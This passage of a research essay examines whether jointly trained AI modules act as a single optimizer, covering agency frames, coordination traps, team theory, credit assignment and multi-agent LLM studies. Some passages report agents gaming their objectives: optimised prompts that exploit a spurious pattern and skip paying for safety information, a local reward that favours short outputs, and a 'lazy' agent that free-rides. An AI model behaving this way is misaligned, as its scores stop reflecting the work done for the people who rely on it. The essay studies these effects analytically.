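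Looking for search gives a different answer. MuZero with frozen parameters still searches for good moves, so part of it is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But if someone changed the rules of chess and didn't retrain it, its learned model would keep predicting the old game, so the frozen program would probably not be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Systems with fixed parameters can still adapt. A searcher built on a language model could read a record of its last fifty searches, detect that queries in quotation marks no longer return anything, and switch to plain keywords. If we treat the record as one of the searcher's inputs, its rule hasn't changed, because it would always have responded to that record the same way. Proposition 16 then applies. If we leave the record out of the model and look only at how the searcher behaves after it has adapted to the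 search engine, its rule does change when the search engine changes, so it can count as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues' mouse is modelled in the second way. Its mechanism is whatever decision rule it settles on after many trials, and the individual trials don't appear in the diagram. This is probably the more useful model for someone who wants to know how a deployed system will behave after a month with a new search engine. But the system is the same in both cases, and the count differs only because the choice of variables does.

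### The choice of frame

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a model includes. If we left the cheese out of the mouse example but kept the mouse's position, their method would lead us to conclude that the mouse wanted to be in a particular square.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. Before we can say whether something is an agent, we have to decide where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these decisions a reference frame and think each is to some extent arbitrary. For example, we could draw the boundary of a learning program built on a neural network around the whole network or only around its last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is best.

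We could draw the boundary of a composite system around the searcher alone, around all three modules, around the modules and the search engine, or around all of that plus the company that retrains the system every month. The three frozen modules mostly don't adapt on their own when the world changes, but the system that includes the company does.

Goals raise a similar difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs toward cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three descriptions predict the same run through the maze. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Several goal descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own setting.

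They also point out that systems with several agents are harder to analyse in practice. If two mice choose at the same moment and compete for the same cheese, the best choice for each depends on what the other will do. Methods exist for solving such problems, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A full comparison of the one-agent and three-agent descriptions could therefore require too much computation for a system that exchanges long texts over many rounds.

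*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it can't be an objective feature of a system. It recommends instead studying how the system's components process information and interact, and proposes that real agency occurs only in systems capable of the highest of three classes of processing.

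Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be found inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This isn't strong evidence, because raw weights are hard to interpret. The probes in the Sokoban studies, which used a network's activity instead of its weights, had more success.

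Frame-dependence is less damaging than it sounds. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but we can still measure it. Once we have chosen the variables and the interventions, whether the single-agent model predicts correctly is a matter of fact. In the actor-critic example, it predicted a switch to action 0 and could have been wrong. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a principle for choosing between frames, though nobody has yet worked out how to formalise this.

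The translation between the two models is harder to defend. Jørgensen and colleagues put almost no restrictions on how interventions translate, and say that any further restrictions should come from the context. Leaving the translation this unrestricted is a problem because, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, under fairly weak assumptions we can match any neural network to any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like.

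They also demonstrated this on language models with random parameters. The task was to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. They patched parts of a model's internal state and checked whether the output changed as an algorithm for the task predicted. With a flexible enough translation, it did so 100% of the time, even though a model with random parameters can't do the task. The problem doesn't arise if the translation has to be linear. As training progressed, a simpler translation was enough for a perfect match, which suggests that a simple translation is evidence that the model really implements the algorithm.

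That theorem concerns networks and fixed algorithms, so it doesn't apply directly to agents. It also doesn't undermine the proof about the actor and the critic, because the translations in that proof leave every value unchanged. It raises more doubt about the searcher, the summariser and the writer, because they exchange text. Someone would have to decide how a query, a note and an answer together count as one agent's choice, and an elaborate enough rule might make almost any three modules look unified. A successful prediction would be much better evidence if the rule were simple and the tester had written it down before the experiment.

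## Whether a shared reward makes the parts act as one

The searcher, the summariser and the writer all receive the same reward, but a model that treats them as a single agent may still predict them poorly. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives a small example in which two parts have exactly the same goal and the single-agent model fails.

### Two parts and one payoff

Each part chooses 0 or 1. Both get a reward of 1 if they both choose 0, a reward of 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. In our system, the summariser might write its notes as sentences (0) or tables (1), and the writer might learn to read one format or the other. Tables would lead to better answers, but a writer that had learned to read sentences couldn't use them.

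If each part plays a best response to the other, two outcomes are stable, one where both use tables and one where both use sentences. The second is stable because if either the writer or the summariser switched to tables alone, the payoff would fall from 1 to 0. A single agent choosing both formats at once would compare the four combinations and pick tables. The two-agent model therefore has two solutions where the single-agent model has one, so the single-agent model isn't a valid abstraction.

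An experiment could distinguish two parts with a shared reward from a single chooser. Suppose the parts have settled on tables, and someone changes the payoffs so that sentences earn 2 and tables earn 1. A single chooser would switch to sentences, but the two parts may stay with tables because a part that switched alone would earn nothing.

### First-mover rationality

This result depends on each part taking the other's choice as given. Jørgensen and colleagues also consider first-mover rationality, in which a part chooses on the assumption that the others will adapt to its choice. To do this, it needs beliefs about which other parts are agents and what their utility functions are. In the example, part 1 picks the d₁ that achieves:

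max over d₁ of [max over d₂ of U(d₁, d₂)]

The writer's best reply is to match whatever format the summariser picks, which gets them 1 for sentences and 2 for tables. So the summariser picks tables, and the same reasoning leads the writer to pick tables too. The only outcome left is the one a single chooser would pick, so the pair counts as one agent under this standard of rationality.

Each part treats itself as the first to move, which is a little odd because they can't both be first. This does no harm here because both calculations lead to the same combination. But if sentences and tables both earned 2, each part would be indifferent, and the two could pick different formats and get nothing. To prevent that, they would also need a shared rule for breaking ties.

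Best response and first-mover rationality use the same payoff and differ only in how the parts choose. Ordinary joint training is closer to best response, because each parameter's gradient measures the effect of changing that parameter while the others stay fixed.

### The same trap in training

Suppose the summariser uses tables with probability p and the writer expects tables with probability q. The average payoff is:

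V = (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2pq

The slope of V is 3q − 1 with respect to p and 3p − 1 with respect to q. So training makes the summariser use tables more often only if the writer already expects them more than a third of the time, and it makes the writer expect tables more often only if the summariser already uses them more than a third of the time.

If both probabilities start at 0.2, both slopes are −0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the probabilities fall to 0.16, then to about 0.11, and reach 0 after two more steps. The system has learned to use only sentences, for a payoff of 1. If both start at 0.4, both slopes are 0.2, and after nine steps the system uses only tables, for a payoff of 2. The starting payoff does not predict the outcome, since the run that ends with the lower payoff starts with the higher one, 0.72 compared with 0.68.

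When the starting points differ and the steps are very small, the system ends up with sentences if p + q starts below 2/3 and with tables if it starts above. If we picked both starting points uniformly at random, about 22% of runs would end with sentences. If the reward for tables were only 1.1 instead of 2, about 45% would.

A learner that assigned a probability to each of the four combinations wouldn't get stuck in the worse outcome. Its average payoff is the probability that both modules use sentences plus twice the probability that both use tables, so moving probability from any other combination to tables with tables always raises the payoff. But this is rarely practical because there are usually too many combinations. Three modules with 1,000 possible outputs each have a billion combinations, compared with 3,000 options when each module's outputs are considered separately.

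Having one central learner adjust both p and q wouldn't help, because Peshkin and colleagues proved that it would make the same updates as separate learners. The learner over combinations avoids the problem because it can make two choices more likely together, which a learner that adjusts only p and q can't do.

### Other ways to get stuck

Gradient descent can also leave a single network at a local optimum, which is easy to confuse with the trap above because the sentence outcome is a local optimum too. The sentence outcome differs in that the system improves only if both the summariser and the writer change. No change to either one alone would help, however large.

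A Nash equilibrium is an outcome that no agent can improve by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is strict if any such change makes things worse. Peshkin and colleagues showed that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient descent. Their proof excludes equilibria at the edge of the parameter space, where ours is, but in our example both slopes there are −1, which keeps the system in the corner. However, a local optimum need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that, with the summariser fixed, the reward has two peaks as the writer's parameter varies, one at 0.6 and one at 0.8. Gradient descent might leave the writer at the lower peak, even though the writer could reach the higher one by changing only its own parameter.

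Developers could find out which problem they have by freezing all the modules except one, retraining that one from many different starting points, and then doing the same for each of the others. If any module improves when retrained alone, it was stuck in a local optimum. If none does, but retraining them all together from a new start gives a better system, the modules had failed to coordinate.

Some coordination failures are easy to escape. In one game that Peshkin and colleagues tested, one agent decides whether the pair takes a safe branch, where they get 5, or a risky one, where they get 10 if their next choices match and lose 10 if they don't. If the other agent chooses more or less at random on the risky branch, the safe branch is better. But when the pair takes the safe branch, the other agent's choice doesn't affect the payoff, so it has no reason to settle on one. The learners typically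 moved toward this outcome at first, but in all ten runs they ended up with nearly 10. They could never give a choice a probability of exactly 0, so the pair still took the risky branch occasionally, which was enough to push the other agent toward a definite choice. The sentence outcome can't be escaped this way, because an occasional table from the summariser only lowers the payoff.

Because a system can get stuck like this, we can't expect a shared reward to produce what one rational chooser would do. But getting stuck doesn't prove that the system contains several agents, since two layers of one network could settle on an inferior code for passing information between them for the same reason.

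### Teams

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, when they developed the theory of teams. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. He places the theory between the study of individual decisions and the study of games. The searcher, the summariser and the writer fit the description quite well, since they share a reward but receive different inputs and produce different outputs.

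Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, gives the basic mathematics. Each member i observes something, yᵢ, and follows a decision rule, δᵢ, that turns the observation into an action. If p(s) is the probability that the world is in state s, and u is the payoff that all the members share, the team's expected payoff is:

Σ p(s) u(s, δ₁(y₁), …, δₙ(yₙ))

An optimal set of rules maximizes this. Varaiya remarks that looking for one is conceptually no different from solving a single agent's problem. He contrasts an optimal set with a person-by-person satisfactory one (other writers say "person-by-person optimal"), which no member can improve by changing their own rule alone. Malikopoulos (2021) notes in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* that the best rules for a team always pass this test, but rules that pass it aren't always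 the best. For example, using sentences passes the test, but using tables is better.

Some teams have only one person-by-person optimum, and it is the best outcome overall. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) describes Radner's 1962 result that this holds when no member's actions affect what another member observes, and the cost the team wants to minimize is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped).

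For example, suppose one part picks a number x, another picks y, and both minimize (x − y)² + (x − 3)². The best y always equals x, and the best x is halfway between y and 3. If y starts at 0, x moves to 1.5, y follows, x moves to 2.25, and so on as both converge to 3. Neither part has to account for how the other will adapt. The choice between sentences and tables doesn't work like this because, when p and q are equal, its payoff V is 1 at one end and 2 at the other but dips to 2/3 in between.

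Radner's condition on information doesn't hold for the question-answering system, because the writer sees the summariser's note, so what the summariser does affects what the writer knows. Gupta and colleagues describe a famous example by Hans Witsenhausen that shows how much harder this makes the problem. One person takes an action, and another has to estimate it from a noisy observation. Even with bell-shaped noise and quadratic costs, which are about as simple as possible, the cost is not a convex function of the first person's strategy once we assume the best possible estimate. An optimal strategy exists, but it isn't linear, and nobody has written down its exact form. *Regularized Stochastic Team Problems* (2020) adds that finding a team's best rules is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every case.

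A team with the best rules may still do worse than one agent who knows everything its members know. Suppose two parts must each match a coin toss, only one of them can see the coin, and they get a reward of 1 only if both match it. They can succeed at most half the time, whereas an agent who saw the coin and made both choices would always succeed. Malikopoulos describes a more suitable comparison, a designer who knows how the team works and picks every member's rules before it starts, without seeing any of the data. An optimal team behaves as such a designer would want. In a jointly trained system, gradient descent has the designer's role, though it may reach rules that are only person-by-person optimal, meaning that no part could improve the result by changing its own rule alone.

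A team can sometimes reach its best rules without a central manager. Malikopoulos argues that in certain teams whose members act in a fixed order with different information, each member can work out a strategy that matches the one a central manager would choose. Like first-mover rationality, this requires the members to reason about the whole team's problem, which a set of trained habits doesn't do.

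### Neither necessary nor sufficient

If the test is predicting behaviour, a shared objective is not sufficient for parts to act as one agent, as the sentence-and-table example shows. It isn't necessary either, since the actor and the critic in the actor-critic system have different objectives but together respond like a single reward-maximizer once the critic has readjusted.

A shared reward still makes the parts more likely to act as one, because it removes the kind of conflict that led the two search services to overload their database. But parts with no conflict of interest may fail to coordinate.

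### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how well one agent can stand in for many people who disagree. It has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility:

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and suffer from the total. The researchers then reduced the citizens' values of a by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

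The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 of these interventions how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers tested its predictions on 500 more and compared them with a baseline that always predicts no change in pollution levels.

They tried three ways of voting. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. In median voting, it picks the median vote. In random dictatorship, it picks one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants.

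| Voting mechanism | Average error | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

We should expect the VCG result, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the country model uses. The match is therefore perfect in theory, and the remaining error comes from estimation. Under random dictatorship, a country's choice depends on which citizen is picked, so the country has no stable preferences for the model to learn.

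The median result is more interesting because the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a country which follows its median voter will behave like an agent of this kind. But the test is weaker than it looks, because the network sets one number for each country, and for any five pollution levels there are five numbers that produce them exactly. The network could therefore predict well just by learning how pollution responds to preferences, even if the countries weren't much like agents. The test would be stricter if each country's number could depend only on its own citizens. The citizens' values also came from fairly narrow ranges, which probably made the countries easier to predict.

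### Compositions that benefit every member

We could also ask whether each part is better off inside the whole, as Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) do in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes it favours. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because language models are trained to maximize the log-probability of text.

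To combine agents, they multiply the distributions together, with weights βᵢ that add up to 1, and rescale the result so that its probabilities also add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

This is logarithmic pooling. Agent i benefits from joining if its average welfare under the pooled distribution is at least as high as under its own:

E_P[log Pᵢ] ≥ E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

A group is unanimously compositional if this holds for every member, and strictly so if every member gains.

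With only two possible outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't combine in a way that helps one without hurting the other. Suppose one agent gives outcome A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. Any pool of the two gives A a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Both agents favour A, so the agent at 0.6 gains and the agent at 0.9 loses. If they favoured different outcomes, both would lose.

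With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain from pooling. Suppose two agents both give a plain answer a probability of 0.7. One gives 0.299 to a table and 0.001 to an essay, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the pool gives the plain answer about 0.95, because each agent gives the other's second choice almost no probability. Each agent's average welfare rises from −0.62 to −0.53.

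Averaging the two distributions leaves the plain answer at 70%, gives the table and the essay 15% each, and lowers each agent's welfare to −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one agent better off without making another worse off. They compare averaging to random dictatorship, since it amounts to picking one agent at random and letting it decide. They also prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights in logarithmic pooling makes every agent better off.

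An agent can also gain by joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. However, if a distribution can be divided into members that all strictly gain, it can still be divided this way after any small enough change, though the members may have to change slightly too.

In the example, both agents gain because the pool is more decisive than either of them. But either agent could have done even better by its own measure, without joining the pool, by always picking the plain answer. A group therefore scores better under this definition of benefit when it concentrates on what its members agree about, which isn't quite the same as serving their interests.

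The theory also doesn't fix the number of agents. Lee and colleagues prove that we can split any distribution that gives every outcome some probability into as many different subagents as we like. Requiring every subagent to gain is stricter, but they say that even subagents that meet this requirement need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.

The theory fits a composite system best when several modules score the same options and the system adds their scores, because adding scores before converting them to probabilities is a form of logarithmic pooling. The searcher, the summariser and the writer don't score the same options. The searcher has probabilities for queries and the writer has probabilities for answers, so to apply the theory, someone would first have to define the searcher's probabilities for final answers.

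## What joint training does to the parts of real systems

Researchers have built several systems much like the searcher, the summariser and the writer. For each, we can ask whether joint training beats training the parts separately, whether the parts keep distinct roles, and whether they come to depend on one another. Researchers usually call the parts agents, even when they are all the same language model with different prompts.

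### Joint training compared with separate training

The clearest comparison comes from Mao and colleagues, whose system, CoMAM, answers multiple-choice questions about long conversations between a user and a chatbot. One module extracts facts from the conversation, a second turns them into a profile of the user, and a third retrieves the relevant memories and answers. Each module has its own parameters. Its reward is:

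rₙ + wₙ × r(answer)

Here rₙ scores the module's own task, such as how many of the relevant facts the extraction module kept, and r(answer) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The weight wₙ is the module's share of the credit. The researchers set it by running the system several times on the same question and checking whether the runs where the module did its own task well were also the ones that ended in a right answer. A closer match gives the module a bigger share.

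For comparison, they also trained one module at a time with the other two frozen, again rewarding it for both its own task and the final answer. The table gives accuracy at three conversation lengths, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| One module at a time, both rewards | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
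| Together, own-task rewards only | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Together, answer reward only | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Together, both rewards, equal credit | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Together, both rewards, adaptive credit | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Joint training with both rewards scored highest at every length. The third row matters more for counting optimizers. In that version, no module was rewarded for a right final answer, yet the system did at least as well as the one whose modules trained separately with that reward. So some of the gain seems to come from modules practising on each other's latest outputs, which doesn't require a common objective. The differences are fairly small. There were only 100 test questions at the shortest length and 200 at the others, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.64 at the shortest length is about two questions.

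Other studies don't compare joint training with separate training. In *MARS*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to act as both a reasoner, which plans and requests web searches, and a reader, which condenses the pages that come back. Both roles get the same reward, based on the final answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the smaller version scored 7.38%, compared with 3.52% for the original model and 5.47% when the reasoner read the raw pages itself. Chen and colleagues credit the gain to the two roles adapting to each other. However, the test only shows that having a reader helps, not that joint training does, because it didn't include a version with a separately trained reader.

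On a larger scale, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a small company in which a chief executive can hire up to eight specialists. The chief executive and the specialists are all copies of the same model, and they send each other messages and share files. Training adds up the rewards that the whole company earned and gives the same credit to every token that any copy wrote. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

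The researchers did not test a version with separately trained specialists here either, but they compared the company with other ways of using the same amount of computation. On a benchmark of olympiad proofs, a single agent scored 23.8% and a company with eight hires scored 39.0%. A single agent that had to write as much text as the whole company scored 38.8%. Eight agents that never communicated, plus a selector that picked one of their answers, came within a point of the company on average across 14 benchmarks. The company's main advantage was that it reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent that wrote more.

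### Dividing the credit

Most of these systems have a credit assignment problem, because a shared reward doesn't distinguish a module that helped from one that got lucky. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning worked on this long before anyone applied it to language models. One early approach was value decomposition, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in the 2010s. It learns a separate value function for each agent, such that the values add up to a prediction of the team's reward:

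Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each agent then picks the action with the highest value on its own list. Because the predicted team reward is the sum of these values, these choices also maximize it. But a sum can't represent cases like the sentences and tables, where the value of writing a table depends on what the writer can read. A later method, QMIX, allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, but it still can't represent this case.

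Another approach, from Foerster and colleagues in 2018, is the counterfactual baseline. It compares what an agent did with what it might have done instead, while holding everyone else's actions fixed:

creditᵢ = Q(a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(a′, a₋ᵢ)

Here, a is what all the agents did, a₋ᵢ is what the others did, and πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i would have chosen a′. Suppose the summariser writes a good note half the time. With a good note the final answer is right 90% of the time, and with a bad one 30%. The baseline is 0.6, so a good note gets a credit of 0.3 and a bad note gets −0.3. If the writer ignored the notes, good and bad notes would both get 0, but a plain shared reward would still give the summariser full credit for every right answer.

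Subtracting a baseline doesn't change what training aims for. If b doesn't depend on the module's own output x, its average effect on the gradient is zero:

Σ p(x) b ∇log p(x) = b ∇Σ p(x) = b ∇1 = 0

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) studies systems in which a mechanism such as a router selects one agent's output to send out. It proves that marginal-contribution signals, which subtract a baseline from the shared reward, keep that reward's gradient, so they can help only by reducing noise. In a test with nine agents, agents trained on one such signal learned faster than those trained on the shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. But rewarding only the agent whose output the router picks changes the objective, because each agent then gains by taking work from the others.

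CoMAM's own-task rewards also change the objective, since the extraction module gets rewarded for keeping relevant facts even when the final answer is wrong. MARS does less than its description suggests. Each role's loss covers only the words that role wrote, and the researchers say these "decoupled gradients" ensure proper credit assignment. But the score-function estimator already gives each module a separate term. Every summary in a successful run still gets the same credit, including any useless ones, and both roles' updates change the same network.

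Newer methods try to measure each agent's contribution directly. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) measures how the outcome would change if one agent's contribution were missing. This method can count the same success twice. If a right answer worth 1 needs both the searcher and the summariser, removing either one reduces the outcome to 0, so each gets a credit of 1. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Here, each agent would get 0.5. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes another option, in which a language model reads the agents' whole conversation and judges what each one contributed.

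### Lazy agents

Poor credit assignment can leave one agent doing almost nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. In the classic case, one agent learns something useful first. When the second agent then tries new actions, it mostly interferes with the first and lowers the team's reward, so it learns to stay passive.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it in ReMA, a system for solving maths problems. One agent plans and monitors progress while another carries out the calculations. They take turns, share all their parameters, and get one reward for the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's turns and recorded how much the predictions for the next turn changed.

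Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the second agent's influence rose slightly and then fell toward zero, as that agent began to leave its turns blank or just summarise the first agent's work. Accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Across seven benchmarks, the two agents averaged 51.97%, while a single agent trained alone averaged 55.08%.

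Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a successful two-turn run, but only 1/4 in an equally successful four-turn run. Early in training, the lazy runs had fewer turns, so training reinforced them more strongly. They say the formula also favours the shorter run when both runs fail. This claim seems mistaken, because a larger weight on a failed run means a larger penalty.

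Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't end it. The researchers then added a reward for influencing later steps and another for restarting well after a bad start. Both agents' influence grew, and the average rose to 58.43%. A misleading step also influences what comes next, but the final-answer reward was still there to discourage such steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that another method, which uses a shared team reward, doesn't directly address free-riding.

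If we counted the lazy version of ReMA as one optimizer, it would be because one of its two agents had stopped mattering, not because the two had come to pursue a goal together. A test of only the final answers might not distinguish these two cases.

### Local rewards that serve one score

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, give each component its own reward and try to keep that reward in line with the score for the whole system. The components can be quite different from one another. Some have parameters to train, while others only have a prompt to rewrite or a setting to adjust. A local reward rₖ is aligned if, for any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻ that component k might produce from its input xₖ:

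rₖ(xₖ, y⁺) ≥ rₖ(xₖ, y⁻) ⟹ E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

R is the score for the whole system, and E averages over what the later components might do with the output. Suppose one note leads to a right answer 80% of the time and another 50% of the time. A local reward that gives them 7 and 3, or 0.1 and 0, is aligned because only the order matters. A reward that gives both notes 5 isn't aligned, because each note would score at least as high as the other, and the condition would then require them to lead to right answers equally often.

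The searcher's local reward ranks queries and the writer's ranks answers, so the two modules have different objectives, and a 7 for a query can't be compared with a 7 for an answer. But as long as the other modules stay the same, a module that chooses an output with a higher local reward also raises the whole system's expected score, or at least doesn't lower it.

That last condition matters because, if the writer has learned to read only sentences, an aligned reward for the summariser will favour sentences, even though both modules would do better if they switched to tables. Wu and colleagues therefore prove only that their method reaches a person-by-person optimum, where no component can improve the score by changing alone. The proof also assumes that each component always has exactly one best setting, given the others.

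In practice, the alignment is only approximate. The researchers train the local rewards on pairs of outputs and update them whenever a component changes, because the change can alter which outputs are best for the other components. Across five systems, the local rewards ranked pairs correctly 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for a medical system to 91% for a coding system. A language model acting as judge was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

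The method improved all five systems and scored on average 11.92% higher, in relative terms, than the best rival method. It raised the score of a system that answers questions requiring facts from several pages from 33.8 to 50.5, while the best rival reached 44.9. The score measured how much the system's wording overlapped with the correct answer, and one local reward had learned to favour short outputs. A module trained on that reward could produce short answers even when people wanted an explanation.

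OPTIMAS updates one component at a time, so its success shows that components can learn to work together without being trained simultaneously. It doesn't show that this is better than joint training, because OPTIMAS was compared mostly with methods for choosing prompts or models.

### Do the parts keep their roles?

Drexler expected optimization to sharpen a system's focus on its task, and CoMAM gives some support for this at the level of modules. Before training, the system performed about equally well whether its three modules shared one set of parameters or had their own. After joint training, the version with separate parameters scored 0.64, 0.70 and 0.66 at the three conversation lengths, while the shared version scored 0.60, 0.59 and 0.59. With adaptive credit, each module also became better at its own task than it did when trained only on rewards for that task. This is a fairly easy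 test of Drexler's claim, because the developers rewarded the modules for doing those tasks.

The company of copies is a harder test, since nobody rewarded particular roles. Zarov and colleagues found that lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of hires on software-building tasks, and reviewing roles from 13% to 26%. Fewer plans divided the programming among several specialists, and more put one agent in charge of the main code while others tested and reviewed it. The copies share all their parameters, so they specialise only through their instructions and what they have read. Training penalised the company for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed, which helps explain the number of hires but not the choice of roles.

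In ReMA, by contrast, one role almost disappeared under a shared reward. A shared reward can therefore sharpen roles or almost eliminate them, depending on details such as how the formula handles the number of turns.

Shah expected integrated systems to perform better, given enough data and computation. CoMAM's gain from joint training fits this, and so does the single agent that beat ReMA. But the most integrated version of CoMAM, which used one set of parameters for everything, did worse than the version with three sets. That isn't strong evidence against Shah, because the models were small and had between 313 and 1,830 training questions. The modules also still exchanged readable text, so we can't learn much from any of these results about the opaque systems he had in mind.

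### Do the parts depend on one another?

Removing any one of CoMAM's modules lowered its accuracy by 7 to 19 percentage points. That would probably happen even if the modules had never adapted to each other, because removing a module also removes the work it does.

A more informative test keeps all three modules but leaves one untrained. At 128,000 tokens, this lowered the score by 9 points for the extraction module, 9 for the profile module and 4 for the retrieval module, or 22 in total. Training all three had raised it by 24. If training one module had helped only when the others were trained too, each omission would have lost most of the 24 points, and the total would have been much higher. The results at the other lengths are similar, with total losses of 16 and 21 points compared with gains of 14 and 22. This suggests that the benefit of training one module doesn't depend very much on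 training the others. However, the two trained modules may have learned to make up for the untrained one, which would hide some of the dependence.

A better test would be to train the whole system twice from different random starting points and then swap the summarisers. If each summariser worked well only with the writer it trained with, each pair would have developed its own convention. If the swap made no difference, the modules would be closer to the interchangeable services that Drexler describes.

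In the company of copies, the specialists and the chief executive relied on the lead engineer. Specialists read the lead's work record 15 times as often as another specialist's. The chief executive checked the other specialists 89% less than it checked similar specialists in teams without a lead. A bad lead could therefore do a lot of damage.

Even if the parts depended on each other completely, that wouldn't make them a single optimizer. A lock and its key are useless without each other, but together they don't optimize for anything.

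### What would show that the whole is an optimizer

Gains from joint training do not show that the whole system is an optimizer, since well-matched habits could produce the same gains.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows how misleading a team's score can be. In its game, two agents each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and it has to pay to do so. The team succeeds if both agents choose the best safe option. An automatic method rewrote the agents' prompts to raise the overall score, without changing any parameters. For one model, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of paying for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

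The agents had stopped helping each other because they no longer needed to. In every game, the unsafe option was the one with the highest listed value, and the new prompts relied on this pattern. Malenfant then kept the prompts fixed and changed the pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option was unrelated to the listed values, and to 0% when it was always the option with the lowest value, although the agents could still have paid for the information.

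This looks like a habit, but it is also consistent with a goal. The agents couldn't know that the pattern had changed, so agents that wanted to avoid the unsafe option but mistook which one it was would have failed in the same way. A fairer test would let them see the failures and then check whether they started seeking information again.

Zarov and colleagues also tested their model outside the company, in a game for eight copies. Each copy could take a guaranteed payment or join a hunt that paid more, but only if at least six joined. Over training, the share that joined fell from 98% to 56%, and successful hunts per three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. In their reasoning, the copies increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payment. They became worse at coordinating even though they had the same parameters, had trained on a collective reward, and would all have gained from coordinating.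 The game paid each copy separately, so the result provides little evidence about how the company behaves on its usual tasks. But it shows that training on one collective reward needn't produce a general tendency to act as one agent.

We could test the searcher, summariser and writer by damaging one module and seeing whether the others compensate. For example, we could alter the summariser so that it drops all family relationships from its notes. The system can search several times, and each module can see the earlier queries and notes. If the whole system steers toward correct answers, the searcher should start sending queries that don't depend on the missing relationship, such as one that names Adrian Peterson directly. If the modules have only learned habits that fit together, the searcher should keep sending the same sort of query and the answers should stay wrong. We would need to try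 several kinds of damage that the system did not encounter in training.

They should also run the test on a system whose modules were trained separately. If only the jointly trained system recovers, joint training is probably the reason. If both recover, the ability to recover may have come from the language models the developers started with.

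## What the answer changes for the safety case for AI services

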